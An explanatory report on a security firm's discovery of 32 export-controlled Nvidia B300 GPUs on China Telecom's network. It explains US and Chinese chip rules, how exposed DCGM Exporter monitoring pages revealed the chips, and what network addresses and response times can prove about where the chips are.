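# The Nvidia B300 chips found in China Telecom's network

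## The B300 chip, China Telecom and the export rules

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported that it had found 32 Nvidia B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned Chinese carrier. US export rules bar the sale of the B300 to China. Liu broke the news for The Information in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, published on October 23, adds that Lava cannot say where the chips physically are. Nvidia replied that chip smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor.

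A B300 chip on a Chinese carrier's network was not necessarily smuggled. US law treats a chip shipped to Shanghai differently from one that a Malaysian company owns and rents to a customer in Shanghai. The Commerce Department changed the rules on this point four weeks after the news broke.

### The chip

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many calculations at once. Nvidia first made GPUs to draw images for video games. The same design suits AI because training or running a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and that work splits easily into thousands of pieces that can run at the same time. The B300 is a data-center GPU based on Blackwell Ultra, the later and more powerful version of Nvidia's Blackwell design.

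The B300 is usually compared with the H200, an older Nvidia data-center GPU that some Chinese companies are now allowed to buy. Memory matters about as much as arithmetic for AI work, because a model's parameters have to be stored close to the processor, and the processor can't work faster than it receives data from memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 8 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's specifications, compared with 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. It does eight-bit arithmetic a little more than twice as fast. It also draws well over 1,000 watts, compared with up to 700 for the H200, so an operator needs substantial power and cooling to run it.

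Manufacturers usually sell the B300 in servers of eight, so Lava's 32 chips would fill four servers. Each server has about 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model and answer users' requests with it. But the installation is small compared with the clusters of many thousands of GPUs that developers use to train leading models.

### The carrier

China Telecom is one of mainland China's three big carriers, alongside China Mobile and China Unicom. The central government controls it through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, the agency that manages the state's stakes in its largest companies. It has more than 400 million mobile subscribers and runs one of the country's main internet backbones. It also sells computing power under the name Tianyi Cloud and leases data-center space to other businesses. Outside the mainland, it sells connections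 and data-center services mainly through China Telecom Global, a Hong Kong subsidiary. A machine "on China Telecom's network" may therefore belong to the carrier, to one of its cloud customers or to a company that only buys its internet connection from the carrier.

The US government has acted against China Telecom before, for reasons unrelated to AI chips. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from investing in companies that the Defense Department had tied to the Chinese military, including China Telecom, and the New York Stock Exchange delisted its shares the following year. The Defense Department named it again in a list of Chinese military companies in June 2021. That October the Federal Communications Commission revoked the US subsidiary's authority to provide telephone service in the United States, and in March 2022 it added the subsidiary's services to its list of communications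 equipment and services that threaten national security.

Under the chip rules, whether China Telecom may have a B300 depends on where it is and where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, not on any of these measures. The rules would cover the company even if no US agency had ever put it on a list.

### Why some H200s can go to China and the B300 cannot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces US export controls. A company needs a license from the bureau to send an advanced AI chip to China. The bureau long reviewed these applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them by default. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

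One limit is that a chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, must be under 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. The B300's is about 36,000 on eight-bit numbers and more than 50,000 on four-bit numbers, and the higher figure counts. The other limit is that memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 and the B300's is about 8,000. A chip must meet both limits, so Nvidia could not bring the B300 within the new policy just by slowing its arithmetic.

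Passing both tests only gets an application read on its merits. The applicant must also show the following:

- US customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale, and chip factories will not divert capacity away from them.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP.
- The chips are not for military or weapons use, and no military or otherwise prohibited user will get remote access to them.
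- The buyer screens its own customers and secures its site, and the applicant hands over a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, Russia and Iran among them.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment, on US soil, before it leaves.

The Bureau of Industry and Security presents these terms as a way to sell an older product without letting China's computing capacity overtake that of the United States. In a bureau press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". For example, the US licensed H200s for the Chinese telecom equipment maker ZTE in July 2026.

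The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The bureau still presumes denial if a trader in Singapore wants to send H200s on to Shenzhen, or if a Chinese company wants them for a subsidiary in Malaysia. A Chinese buyer can therefore have a better chance of getting a license for chips it will use in China than for chips it will use abroad. The testing requirement helps explain this, since a US laboratory cannot test a chip in the United States after it has left the country.

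Every application to export a B300 to China, from any country, faces a presumption of denial. The bureau could in principle still approve one, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that Trump has said Nvidia's Blackwell chips will not be sold to China. A B300 in a Chinese data center therefore almost certainly has no license, though an H200 there may have one.

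### Hong Kong and subsidiaries abroad

Much of China Telecom's international business runs through Hong Kong, but operating there does not avoid the rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. China belongs to "Country Group D:5", the label used throughout the regulations for countries under a US arms embargo.

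On paper, China Telecom can't avoid the export rules by using an overseas subsidiary either. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. Supplying a China Telecom unit in Frankfurt therefore requires the same license as supplying one in Guangzhou.

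For about a year, however, exporters had some reason to wonder whether the 2023 requirement still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which folded that requirement into a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, states that the 2023 requirement remained in force because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

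Chinese AI companies may already have obtained some chips by then. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported doubts over whether they had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Blackwell chips without the necessary licenses. A bureau spokesperson told the outlet that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023".

The guidance also contains a concession that could matter for chips on China Telecom's network. It does not require bona fide data-center operators who otherwise follow the export rules to stop using, storing or servicing advanced chips "until further notice". If a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company bought B300s during the year of confusion, the sale probably needed a license that nobody obtained, but the bureau has not told the subsidiary to stop using them. The concession does not permit anyone to move such chips into China.

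### Diversion, smuggling and remote rental

The export regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a single foreign country. Diversion means moving a controlled product to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Diversion that breaks the law, for example by skipping a required license, counts as smuggling in this report.

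The first step in such a scheme can be legal. When Lava made its discovery, a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia could buy B300s without a US license. Somebody broke the export rules by sending the servers on to China. Tom's Hardware writes that chips like the B300 can go only to "whitelisted buyers" who agree not to pass them to sanctioned parties. That overstates what the government required at the time, though Nvidia and the server makers may impose terms of their own.

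Besides illegal shipments of the chips, the regulations forbid false statements to the US government in connection with an export, such as naming a sham end user. They also forbid anyone to buy, store, service or use a controlled item knowing that it was exported illegally. A data center that knowingly runs smuggled servers is thus also in breach, though one that does not know their history may not be. The May 2026 concession fits this reading, since the bureau would hardly need to excuse "ongoing use" if use could never be a violation.

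Remote rental is treated differently because the chips stay in a foreign data center, where a Chinese company pays for computing time and connects over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the legal basis to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the bureau concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014. Chinese companies used this opening, including INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that gained access to 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta.

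The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules on remote access on November 19. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment. (Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier documents used "Artificial Intelligence".) An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. A data center that begins to serve such companies after the chips have arrived also needs a license. Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those run by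 online shops and social networks, are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data center or across several that are linked and operated as one. Fewer than 240 B300s reach that threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta would exceed it many times over. Lava's 32 chips total less than 2 million TPP. If a foreign data center rents only those chips to Chinese customers, the new rental control does not apply to them.

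The same rule added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting duties. The government can now review the first sale in the chain, which previously required no license application.

| What happens to a B300 | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
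|---|---|---|
| A seller ships it to mainland China or Hong Kong | License needed, denial presumed | Same |
| A seller ships it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | License needed since November 2023, though some exporters doubted it in 2025–26 | License needed |
| A seller ships it to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | No license needed | License needed |
| That company sends it on to China | License needed, denial presumed | Same |
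| That company keeps it and rents it to a Chinese customer | No license needed, on the bureau's earlier opinions | License needed if the total exceeds 12 million TPP |

The entry for past rentals is less settled than the others. Wiley Rein's lawyers state flatly that US controls did not bar remote access before November, but Morrison Foerster points out that the new rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-center projects that served Chinese companies. The bureau may treat some of those projects as violations, and a court could disagree.

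### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips, but because it wants Chinese companies to buy from domestic chipmakers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. When the US eased its export review of the H200 in January 2026, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China cannot have rejected it entirely, or there would have been no reason to license sales to ZTE six months later.

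A stricter measure is more relevant to a state-owned carrier. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had issued guidance requiring new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing may have adjusted the policy since.

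Beijing's guidance depends on who funds a project, and a state-owned company's buildings can house equipment that private customers paid for. If the 32 B300s are in a new state-funded data center on the mainland, whoever installed them has probably gone against both Beijing's guidance and Washington's rules. A private company that rents a few racks from China Telecom might have to worry only about Washington's rules.

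## How a security firm found the chips

Lava found the chips by reading status pages that server operators had left open to the internet. Nvidia's monitoring software, DCGM Exporter, publishes a page of readings about a server's GPUs, including which model they are. HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), a short Hungarian news report, links the 32 B300s to DCGM Exporter and notes that no password protected the data.

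The B300s seem to have turned up during a larger survey. Michael Katchinskiy, a researcher at Lava, had noticed how much these pages revealed and wanted to know how many were public. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the survey worked and where the machines were. *Lava flags NVIDIA DCGM flaw exposing AI GPU servers* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds figures on who ran the machines and how busy they were.

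### What DCGM Exporter publishes

A company that runs hundreds of GPUs needs to know when one overheats, develops memory errors or sits unused. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, or DCGM, takes these readings from the chips, and DCGM Exporter makes them available to other machines:

1. The exporter collects each GPU's temperature, workload, memory use, power draw and errors.
2. It puts the readings on a web page as plain text, usually at port 9400. (A port is a numbered entrance through which a computer accepts one kind of connection.)
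3. A separate program fetches the page at regular intervals and stores the readings. Many operators use Prometheus, a free monitoring program, and view the stored readings as charts.

The collecting program normally runs on another machine, so the page has to be available over a network. The exporter sends it over HTTP, the basic web protocol, without encryption unless the operator turns encryption on. An ordinary browser can therefore open the page, as Prometheus does.

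The software's public documentation, Nvidia's *DCGM-Exporter*, includes some sample output. This is one line of it, with the long identifier cut short:

```
DCGM_FI_DEV_SM_CLOCK{gpu="0", UUID="GPU-604ac76c-..."} 139
```

- `DCGM_FI_DEV_SM_CLOCK` is the name of the reading. Here it is the clock speed, in megahertz, of the GPU's "streaming multiprocessors", the units that do the arithmetic.
- `gpu="0"` is the chip's number within the server, counting from zero. An eight-GPU server would have lines for 0 through 7.
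- `UUID="GPU-604ac76c-..."` is the chip's unique identifier.
- `139` is the value. Data-center GPUs run at well over 1,000 megahertz under load, so this one was probably idle.

A chip's UUID stays the same if the chip moves to another server or the server gets a new internet address. It differs from the serial number printed on the board and doesn't contain the name of a buyer or country, so an outsider can't tell from the UUID alone who bought the chip. Nvidia or a server maker might be able to, if it recorded which UUID went into which server.

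This sample line doesn't include the GPU's model, but in practice exporters commonly add it as another label inside the braces. Lava's data did include the exact model, according to Markovic. This label matters most on the page for export controls, because without it Lava could have counted the chips on a Chinese network but could not readily have told a B300 from an H200, which may be there under a US license.

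The exporter sends its labels as plain text without a digital signature, so somebody could set up a web page that imitates an exporter and lists B300s that don't exist. Security researchers run decoy servers like this, called honeypots, to attract and study attackers. But a decoy is an unlikely explanation for 32 chips on a state-owned carrier's network, and a crude one would be fairly easy to catch. A real B300's memory readings should add up to about twice an H200's, and its temperature and power draw should rise and fall with the workload. It is unclear whether Lava made these checks.

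Some of the numbers on a page are placeholders. In Nvidia's sample, the memory temperature is listed as 9223372036854775794 degrees Celsius, a value the software returns when a GPU doesn't support a reading. A survey that added or averaged raw values would have to remove such entries first. Counting models and UUIDs avoids this problem.

The page can also contain hints about what a GPU is being used for. Many operators run their software on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs over a group of servers. The documentation's sample for Kubernetes has three more labels, `container`, `namespace` and `pod`, which can hold the names the operator gave to a program and its workspace. They are blank in the sample, but on a working system they might contain the name of a customer, a project or an AI model, or an abbreviation that means nothing to an outsider.

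### Why the pages were open

The exporter can protect its page with encryption and passwords, but only if the operator writes a settings file and points the program to it. The first command in Nvidia's instructions starts the exporter without that file and opens port 9400 on the server. If the server has a public internet address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can then see the readings. A firewall would limit access to the company's own network.

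The developers of Prometheus have long treated such readings as harmless. *Observability Exposed*, a study of the risk by the security company TrendAI, notes that Prometheus's security guidelines do not class metrics as secret. When the testing firm Cure53 flagged the open pages in 2018, the developers regarded them as expected behavior. This makes sense for most of what the pages contain, since a stranger gains little from learning a processor's temperature.

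Researchers had used the same approach before. In 2021, *Don't Let Prometheus Steal Your Fire*, from the software company JFrog, described a search for open Prometheus servers through Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines that catalog devices connected to the internet. Shodan returned almost 27,000 hosts (computers that answer at an internet address), and ZoomEye returned 43,000. JFrog was looking for passwords and other secrets that operators had exposed by accident. Lava applied the idea to a narrower program whose pages happen to identify expensive, export-controlled hardware.

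Both companies found that every host they identified gave its data to anyone who requested it. Markovic quotes Katchinskiy as writing that "none required authentication". This is less alarming than it sounds, because a host that requires a password returns no readings, so a scanner can't easily tell that it runs DCGM Exporter. Lava's survey therefore shows how many operators left the page open, but not what share of all operators did so.

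While testing the exporter, Lava also found a flaw, registered as CVE-2026-47483, that lets outsiders crash the monitoring service. Lava did not use it to find the chips. Nvidia published a security bulletin on July 28, 2026, and fixed the flaw in version 4.8.2. *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), a record with the same date from the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10.

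### The four scans

Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026. It found about 2,100 hosts with an open DCGM Exporter page, which together listed more than 12,000 different GPUs. The hosts were linked to nearly 300 organizations. They averaged nearly six GPUs each, so the survey must have included many machines smaller than the eight-GPU servers that usually hold B300s.

| Country | GPUs | Share of the total |
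|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,274 | 44% |
| Romania | 2,054 | about 17% |
| China | 1,967 | about 16% |
| All others | about 2,700–2,800 | about 23% |

Markovic gives the three country counts and the US share, and the other figures follow from them. The figures are a poor guide to how many GPUs each country has. Romania ranks slightly ahead of China, which has one of the world's largest computing industries. The US figure is also tiny, given that single American data centers hold more than 100,000 GPUs. The table mostly reflects where operators were careless, and one big operator with an open network can move a country up several places.

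The 12,000 GPUs included B300s, H200s and H100s, as well as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which Nvidia sells mainly to gamers. Lagonsin reports that farms of consumer GPUs and cryptocurrency-mining machines accounted for 35 percent. "Neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, had 25 percent, and traditional hosting and data-center companies had 19 percent. The remaining fifth or so was spread among others, including universities, telecommunications companies and the large public clouds.

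Lava valued the hardware at roughly $100 million, using approximate market prices. That averages about $8,000 per GPU, a fraction of the price of a new data-center GPU, so cheaper cards must have made up much of the total. Not all of the 1,967 GPUs in China are banned chips. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best data-center GPUs without a license until the autumn of 2022, and Nvidia later designed weaker models for them that complied with the rules of the time. Many of those chips are presumably still running.

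About 60 percent of the GPUs showed zero utilization when Lava observed them, meaning they had run no program during a short period just before. This can happen because a GPU's owner has no use for it, because one job has just finished and the next has not begun, or because an AI model is loaded in its memory but has no user request to process. Four scans in three months are too few to distinguish these cases, so the figure doesn't show that operators were wasting 60 percent of their hardware.

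Lava separately found 12,096 servers with an open page from Node Exporter, a similar program that reports on the server instead of its GPUs. (The number is close to the GPU count by coincidence.) Those pages listed server models, firmware versions, host names and networking equipment. For some machines, Lava could match the two kinds of page and work out which server a GPU was in. If the GPU was a banned chip, investigators could then ask the server's manufacturer who had bought that model.

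### How the UUIDs prevent double counting

Lava counted each GPU's UUID once, however often and wherever it appeared, because repeated scans find many of the same machines. A server with eight GPUs that answers all four scans produces 32 GPU entries, which a careless count would treat as four servers. Counting by UUID gives eight GPUs, even if the server had a new internet address in every scan. Comparing addresses would remove only some of the duplicates, because operators change addresses and several servers can share one.

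In another survey, on May 6, Lava searched for openly reachable management controllers, the small built-in computers that let administrators restart or repair a server remotely. It found 36,872 of them by address. BTW Media, a technology news site, cautioned that this was a count of addresses at one moment, not of servers or customers, because an address can pass to a new owner or lead to more than one machine. The same problem could affect the GPU survey's figure of about 2,100 hosts, but its figure of 12,000 GPUs should be reliable.

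It is much more likely that Lava saw 32 different UUIDs in China Telecom's network than that it counted the same B300s repeatedly, because its published totals are of unique GPUs and the news reports all refer to 32 chips. If Lava had counted sightings, there might be only eight B300s, since one eight-GPU server would produce 32 sightings over four scans.

UUIDs also let Lava follow a chip over time. Lagonsin writes that the firm could recognize individual GPUs and see their workload change even when the host name or address was different. In principle, this could reveal diversion. If a B300 appeared on a Malaysian company's network in March and on a Chinese network in May, that would be strong evidence that somebody had moved the chip, or at least changed the server's connection. There is no sign that Lava saw anything like this with the 32 chips.

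### The 32 chips on China Telecom's network

The survey's most newsworthy result was 32 B300s, enough for four servers, on a China Telecom network. They make up about 0.3 percent of the survey's GPUs, if they come from the same scans. Liu reported that Lava found them through monitoring systems "linked to" the carrier's network. Such a link does not establish who owned the servers or, as Tom's Hardware noted, where they were.

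The rest of Lava's survey suggests that the owner may well have been someone other than China Telecom. Some of the open pages were on machines at cloud companies that rent out GPUs, such as DigitalOcean, Lambda, Nebius, Northern Data and Voltage Park. According to these companies, their customers had set up most of the pages. Voltage Park had the largest group, with 71 open DCGM Exporter hosts, and confirmed that customers had installed the exporter on all 71. One of China Telecom's cloud or data-center customers could have done the same. But China Telecom does not appear to have commented publicly, and it may have been running the servers for its own use.

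It is unclear whether the 32 chips are among the 1,967 that Lava counted in China. If Lava assigned their addresses to China, they would be included and would make up 1.6 percent of the Chinese total. But China Telecom also sells connections outside the mainland, and Lava may have counted chips on those parts of the network under another country. Lava may also have found the 32 chips in a later search, but the spring scans are the most likely source because they found B300s.

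If so, the scans were between almost five and almost eight months old when the reports came out in late October. Operators can move four servers in a day, so the chips may have left China Telecom's network long before then. The scans also came before the US guidance of May 31, which settled the doubts about licenses for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, though this matters only if the chips were abroad.

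It is also unclear what the servers were doing. The exporter's readings would have shown Lava whether the chips were busy and how much memory and power they were using. Steady heavy use of all 32 for days would suggest training or fine-tuning a model, while use that rose during the day and fell at night would suggest a service answering people's requests. But somebody would have to check the page many times between scans to see a daily pattern. Even a complete record would not have identified the user unless the operator had put a name in one of the Kubernetes labels.

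Lava's count of 32 is a minimum, because the firm could see a B300 only if its operator ran DCGM Exporter, connected the server to the public internet and failed to restrict access. A company with a competent security team would usually restrict access, and anyone who knew the chips were contraband would have another reason to do so. Lava's method would give the same result whether Chinese networks held many more B300s or hardly any others. The total can't be estimated by scaling up from the 32, because the share of operators who leave the page open is unknown and probably differs a lot between a mining farm and a state-owned carrier.

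### Lava's commercial interest

Lava, a security company, benefits when the operators of AI data centers worry about security. Its survey of management controllers, which SecurityBrief US covered in July, was much like the GPU survey: the firm scanned the internet for a neglected part of the server, reported finding a large number exposed, and recommended that operators take that part off the public internet. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's co-founder and chief technology officer, commented on both surveys. Kadkoda told Lagonsin, about the GPU survey, that cloud companies were adding capacity faster than they could secure it and that customers often did not know what they were exposing.

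This interest probably affected what Lava chose to emphasize more than what it found. The $100 million valuation makes a collection that includes thousands of consumer cards sound more impressive, and a state-owned Chinese carrier attracts more press than a Romanian GPU farm. Markovic had covered the survey on October 9, about two weeks before the China Telecom finding brought it to a much wider audience. But inventing the readings would be a serious risk for a security firm, because Nvidia could ask for the UUIDs and find that they did not belong to any B300.

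Other researchers will find it harder to repeat the survey. Lava reported the open pages to the affected cloud providers, which worked with their customers to close them. It also advised all operators to let only their own monitoring systems reach the exporter. Whoever runs the four servers on China Telecom's network has had that advice since October and has a strong reason to follow it. Checking the finding now would probably require Lava's original records or someone else's older scan that included port 9400.

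## What a network address proves about where the chips are

Tom's Hardware notes that Lava could not pinpoint the 32 chips, but the same article asks how they "turned up in a Chinese data center". Lava observed less than that. Something at an internet address linked to China Telecom returned readings that listed B300s. Anyone who concludes that China Telecom is running illegal chips in China also accepts five further claims:

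1. The readings came from real B300s.
2. The address belongs to China Telecom's network.
3. The servers are in China.
4. China Telecom owns or runs them, and not one of its customers.
5. No US license covered them.

Some of the five matter more than others. If the servers are in mainland China, somebody almost certainly broke US law, whoever owns them, but if they are abroad, whether anyone broke it depends mostly on the owner.

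### Are the readings real?

Someone elsewhere couldn't have faked the China Telecom address just by putting it on outgoing data as the source address. DCGM Exporter sends its page over TCP, which starts with a short exchange in which each computer has to answer the other correctly, and the scanner's half of that exchange would have gone to the real address. So whatever sent the page was either receiving traffic at that address or was on the route to it.

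Somebody with a server on the network could still have made up the page's contents, though a decoy is unlikely. If the readings were false, there was no chip to export and nobody broke the export rules. Besides the readings themselves, Lava's one possible check was a profiling page, which developers use to see what a program is doing internally and which could have confirmed that the real exporter was running. Markovic reports that about a quarter of the exposed hosts served such pages, but it is unclear whether the China Telecom machine did.

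### Whose address is it?

Regional registries assign internet addresses in blocks and publish who holds each block. APNIC is the registry for Asia and the Pacific, including China. An operator groups its blocks into an autonomous system (AS) with a registered number, and the system's routers announce which blocks other networks can reach through it. China Telecom has several. AS4134 is its main domestic backbone, AS4809 is a premium network for business traffic, and AS23764 belongs to China Telecom Global, its Hong Kong subsidiary.

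Anyone with the address can look up the registry entry and the announcements. Public archives of announcements go back many years, so this check still works even though the scans probably took place last spring. This makes the link to China Telecom's network the easiest of the five claims to verify.

The system can still mislead, because routers originally accepted one another's announcements without checking them. In April 2010 a China Telecom network wrongly announced routes to tens of thousands of address blocks belonging to other operators for about 18 minutes. Other networks can also wrongly announce China Telecom's addresses. On the mailing list of NANOG (2026), a North American association of network operators, a single poster alleged in May that another network had manually entered China Telecom's main block of newer-style (IPv6) addresses in its router settings. Many networks now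 reject announcements that conflict with signed records, and a false route that lasted long enough to distort a survey would probably also have left traces in the archives.

Carriers also lend addresses to their customers, so the registry may list a block under China Telecom while a hosting company uses it. A large customer may instead have its own autonomous system that connects through the carrier. The phrase "linked to" in Liu's report could cover either arrangement.

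### Are the servers in China?

No registry records where a machine is. The country in a registry entry usually reflects where the holder of the address block is established, and a company can use its addresses wherever it has equipment. Commercial databases estimate location by combining registry entries with timing measurements and "geofeeds", files in which operators list where they use their own addresses. Nobody has to check these files. The NANOG poster complained, for example, that the accused network's geofeed still listed a site in Shanghai.

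These databases usually get the country right for home broadband, where a block of addresses serves the same towns for years. They do worse with blocks that carriers and hosting companies use for servers, because an operator can move such a block from Hong Kong to Frankfurt by changing router settings.

Knowing the address's autonomous system would narrow down the chips' location considerably. An address in AS4134 would very probably belong to a machine in mainland China, while one in AS23764 might belong to a machine in Hong Kong, Singapore or Europe. It is unclear which of the carrier's autonomous systems contained Lava's address.

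Even a machine at a mainland address may only be passing on readings from somewhere else. Companies often collect readings from all their servers on one central machine. If INF Tech, the Shanghai startup that rented Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta, had copied the Jakarta readings to an unprotected monitoring server in Shanghai, a scan would have found Blackwell GPUs at a Chinese address although every chip was in Indonesia. Relayed readings are a less likely explanation for the 32 B300s if Lava read them directly from DCGM Exporter, which normally runs on the GPU server itself. But an operator can forward the exporter's port from one country to another.

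China Telecom's domestic network is far larger than its international one, so a random server on the carrier's addresses is probably in China. But companies outside China can buy B300s openly, while those in China need a smuggler, so a B300 should be more likely than other servers to be on the international part of the network. The mainland still seems the more likely location, but not by enough to treat that as established.

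### Who owns the servers, and did they have a license?

Nothing in the address or the readings identifies the owner, who may well be one of China Telecom's customers.

Outsiders can't check directly whether the B300s had an export license, because US law generally keeps license applications confidential. But US policy makes a license for B300s in China very unlikely. Nvidia could also have countered the story by mentioning a license, but it dismissed smuggling as insignificant instead.

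The table applies the rules as they stood when Lava scanned in the spring.

| Where the B300s were and who owned them | Did somebody break US rules? |
|---|---|
| In mainland China or Hong Kong, owned by China Telecom | Almost certainly. Sending them there required a license. |
| In mainland China or Hong Kong, owned by a customer | Almost certainly, even if the customer was not Chinese. China Telecom was in breach only if it knew that the chips were there illegally. |
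| Abroad, owned by China Telecom or another Chinese company | Probably. The sale required a license, though the May guidance lets bona fide data centers keep using such chips for now. |
| Abroad, owned by a non-Chinese company that used China Telecom's connection | Probably not, if the company could buy B300s freely where it was. |
| Abroad, with a machine in China passing on the readings | It depends on the owner, as in the two cases above. |
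| Nowhere, because the readings were false | No. |

A non-Chinese owner abroad could probably also have rented all 32 chips to Chinese customers without a license.

### Why 32 can't be scaled up

The total number of B300s on the network is unknown because nobody knows what share of them a scan can detect. There would be about 320 if a scan could detect one in ten, or 32,000 if it could detect one in a thousand.

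The four servers Lava saw also amount to a single case, since they probably belong to one operator who made one mistake. If such cases occur independently and at random, one sighting gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number of sightings. An estimate of the total would therefore be uncertain by a factor of about 200, even if the visible share were known exactly.

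Lava could use its four scans to estimate how many exposed GPUs it had missed, using a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a pond. They mark some fish, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If they mark 100 fish and 20 of the next 100 they catch have marks, the pond holds about 500. GPU identifiers would serve as the marks. But the method assumes that any fish could be caught, so it can't account for GPUs in servers that a firewall hides from every scan.

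Lava's scans presumably covered only IPv4, the older kind of internet address, in which case they also missed servers reachable only by IPv6, the newer kind. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a scanner with a fast connection can try one port on all of them in about an hour. China Telecom's main IPv6 block alone contains about 3 × 10³² addresses, far too many to try one by one.

If the readings were real, at least 32 B300s were on networks linked to China Telecom. But the four servers could be abroad, so Lava's finding is compatible with there being no B300s in mainland China.

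### Measuring distance by delay

Timing a machine's answers gives better evidence of its location than looking up its address. Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a server sends a signal and gets an answer 10 milliseconds later, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the other machine is within 1,000 kilometers. In general:

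maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A machine is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its response time, since cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay. A machine can also wait before answering, which makes it appear farther away. But its answer can't travel faster than light, so timing can prove that a machine is close but not that it is far away.

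Response times can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there could respond to a server in Singapore in little more than 3 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur responds within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in China. A response after 40 milliseconds would need explaining, but it would not prove that the chip had been moved to Shenzhen, because a poor connection could also cause the delay.

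Lava could have timed the China Telecom machine in the same way. A reply to a server in Frankfurt within 5 milliseconds would have ruled out China. Showing that the machine is in China is harder, because the measuring server has to be close to it. A reply to a server in Hong Kong within 10 milliseconds would only put the machine within 1,000 kilometers, a range that includes Taipei and Hanoi. A reply within 1 millisecond would put it within 100 kilometers, in Hong Kong, Macau or the neighboring part of the mainland, and exporting the chips to any of these requires a license. The result would locate only the machine that replied, which might be relaying readings from GPUs elsewhere.

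Designers of location checks for chips deal with relays by making the chip sign its answer:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

A smuggler could set up a computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen, but that computer would not have the key. It would have to forward each number to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, and the delay would show that the chip was elsewhere. The location check fails if someone extracts the key, and it can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected.

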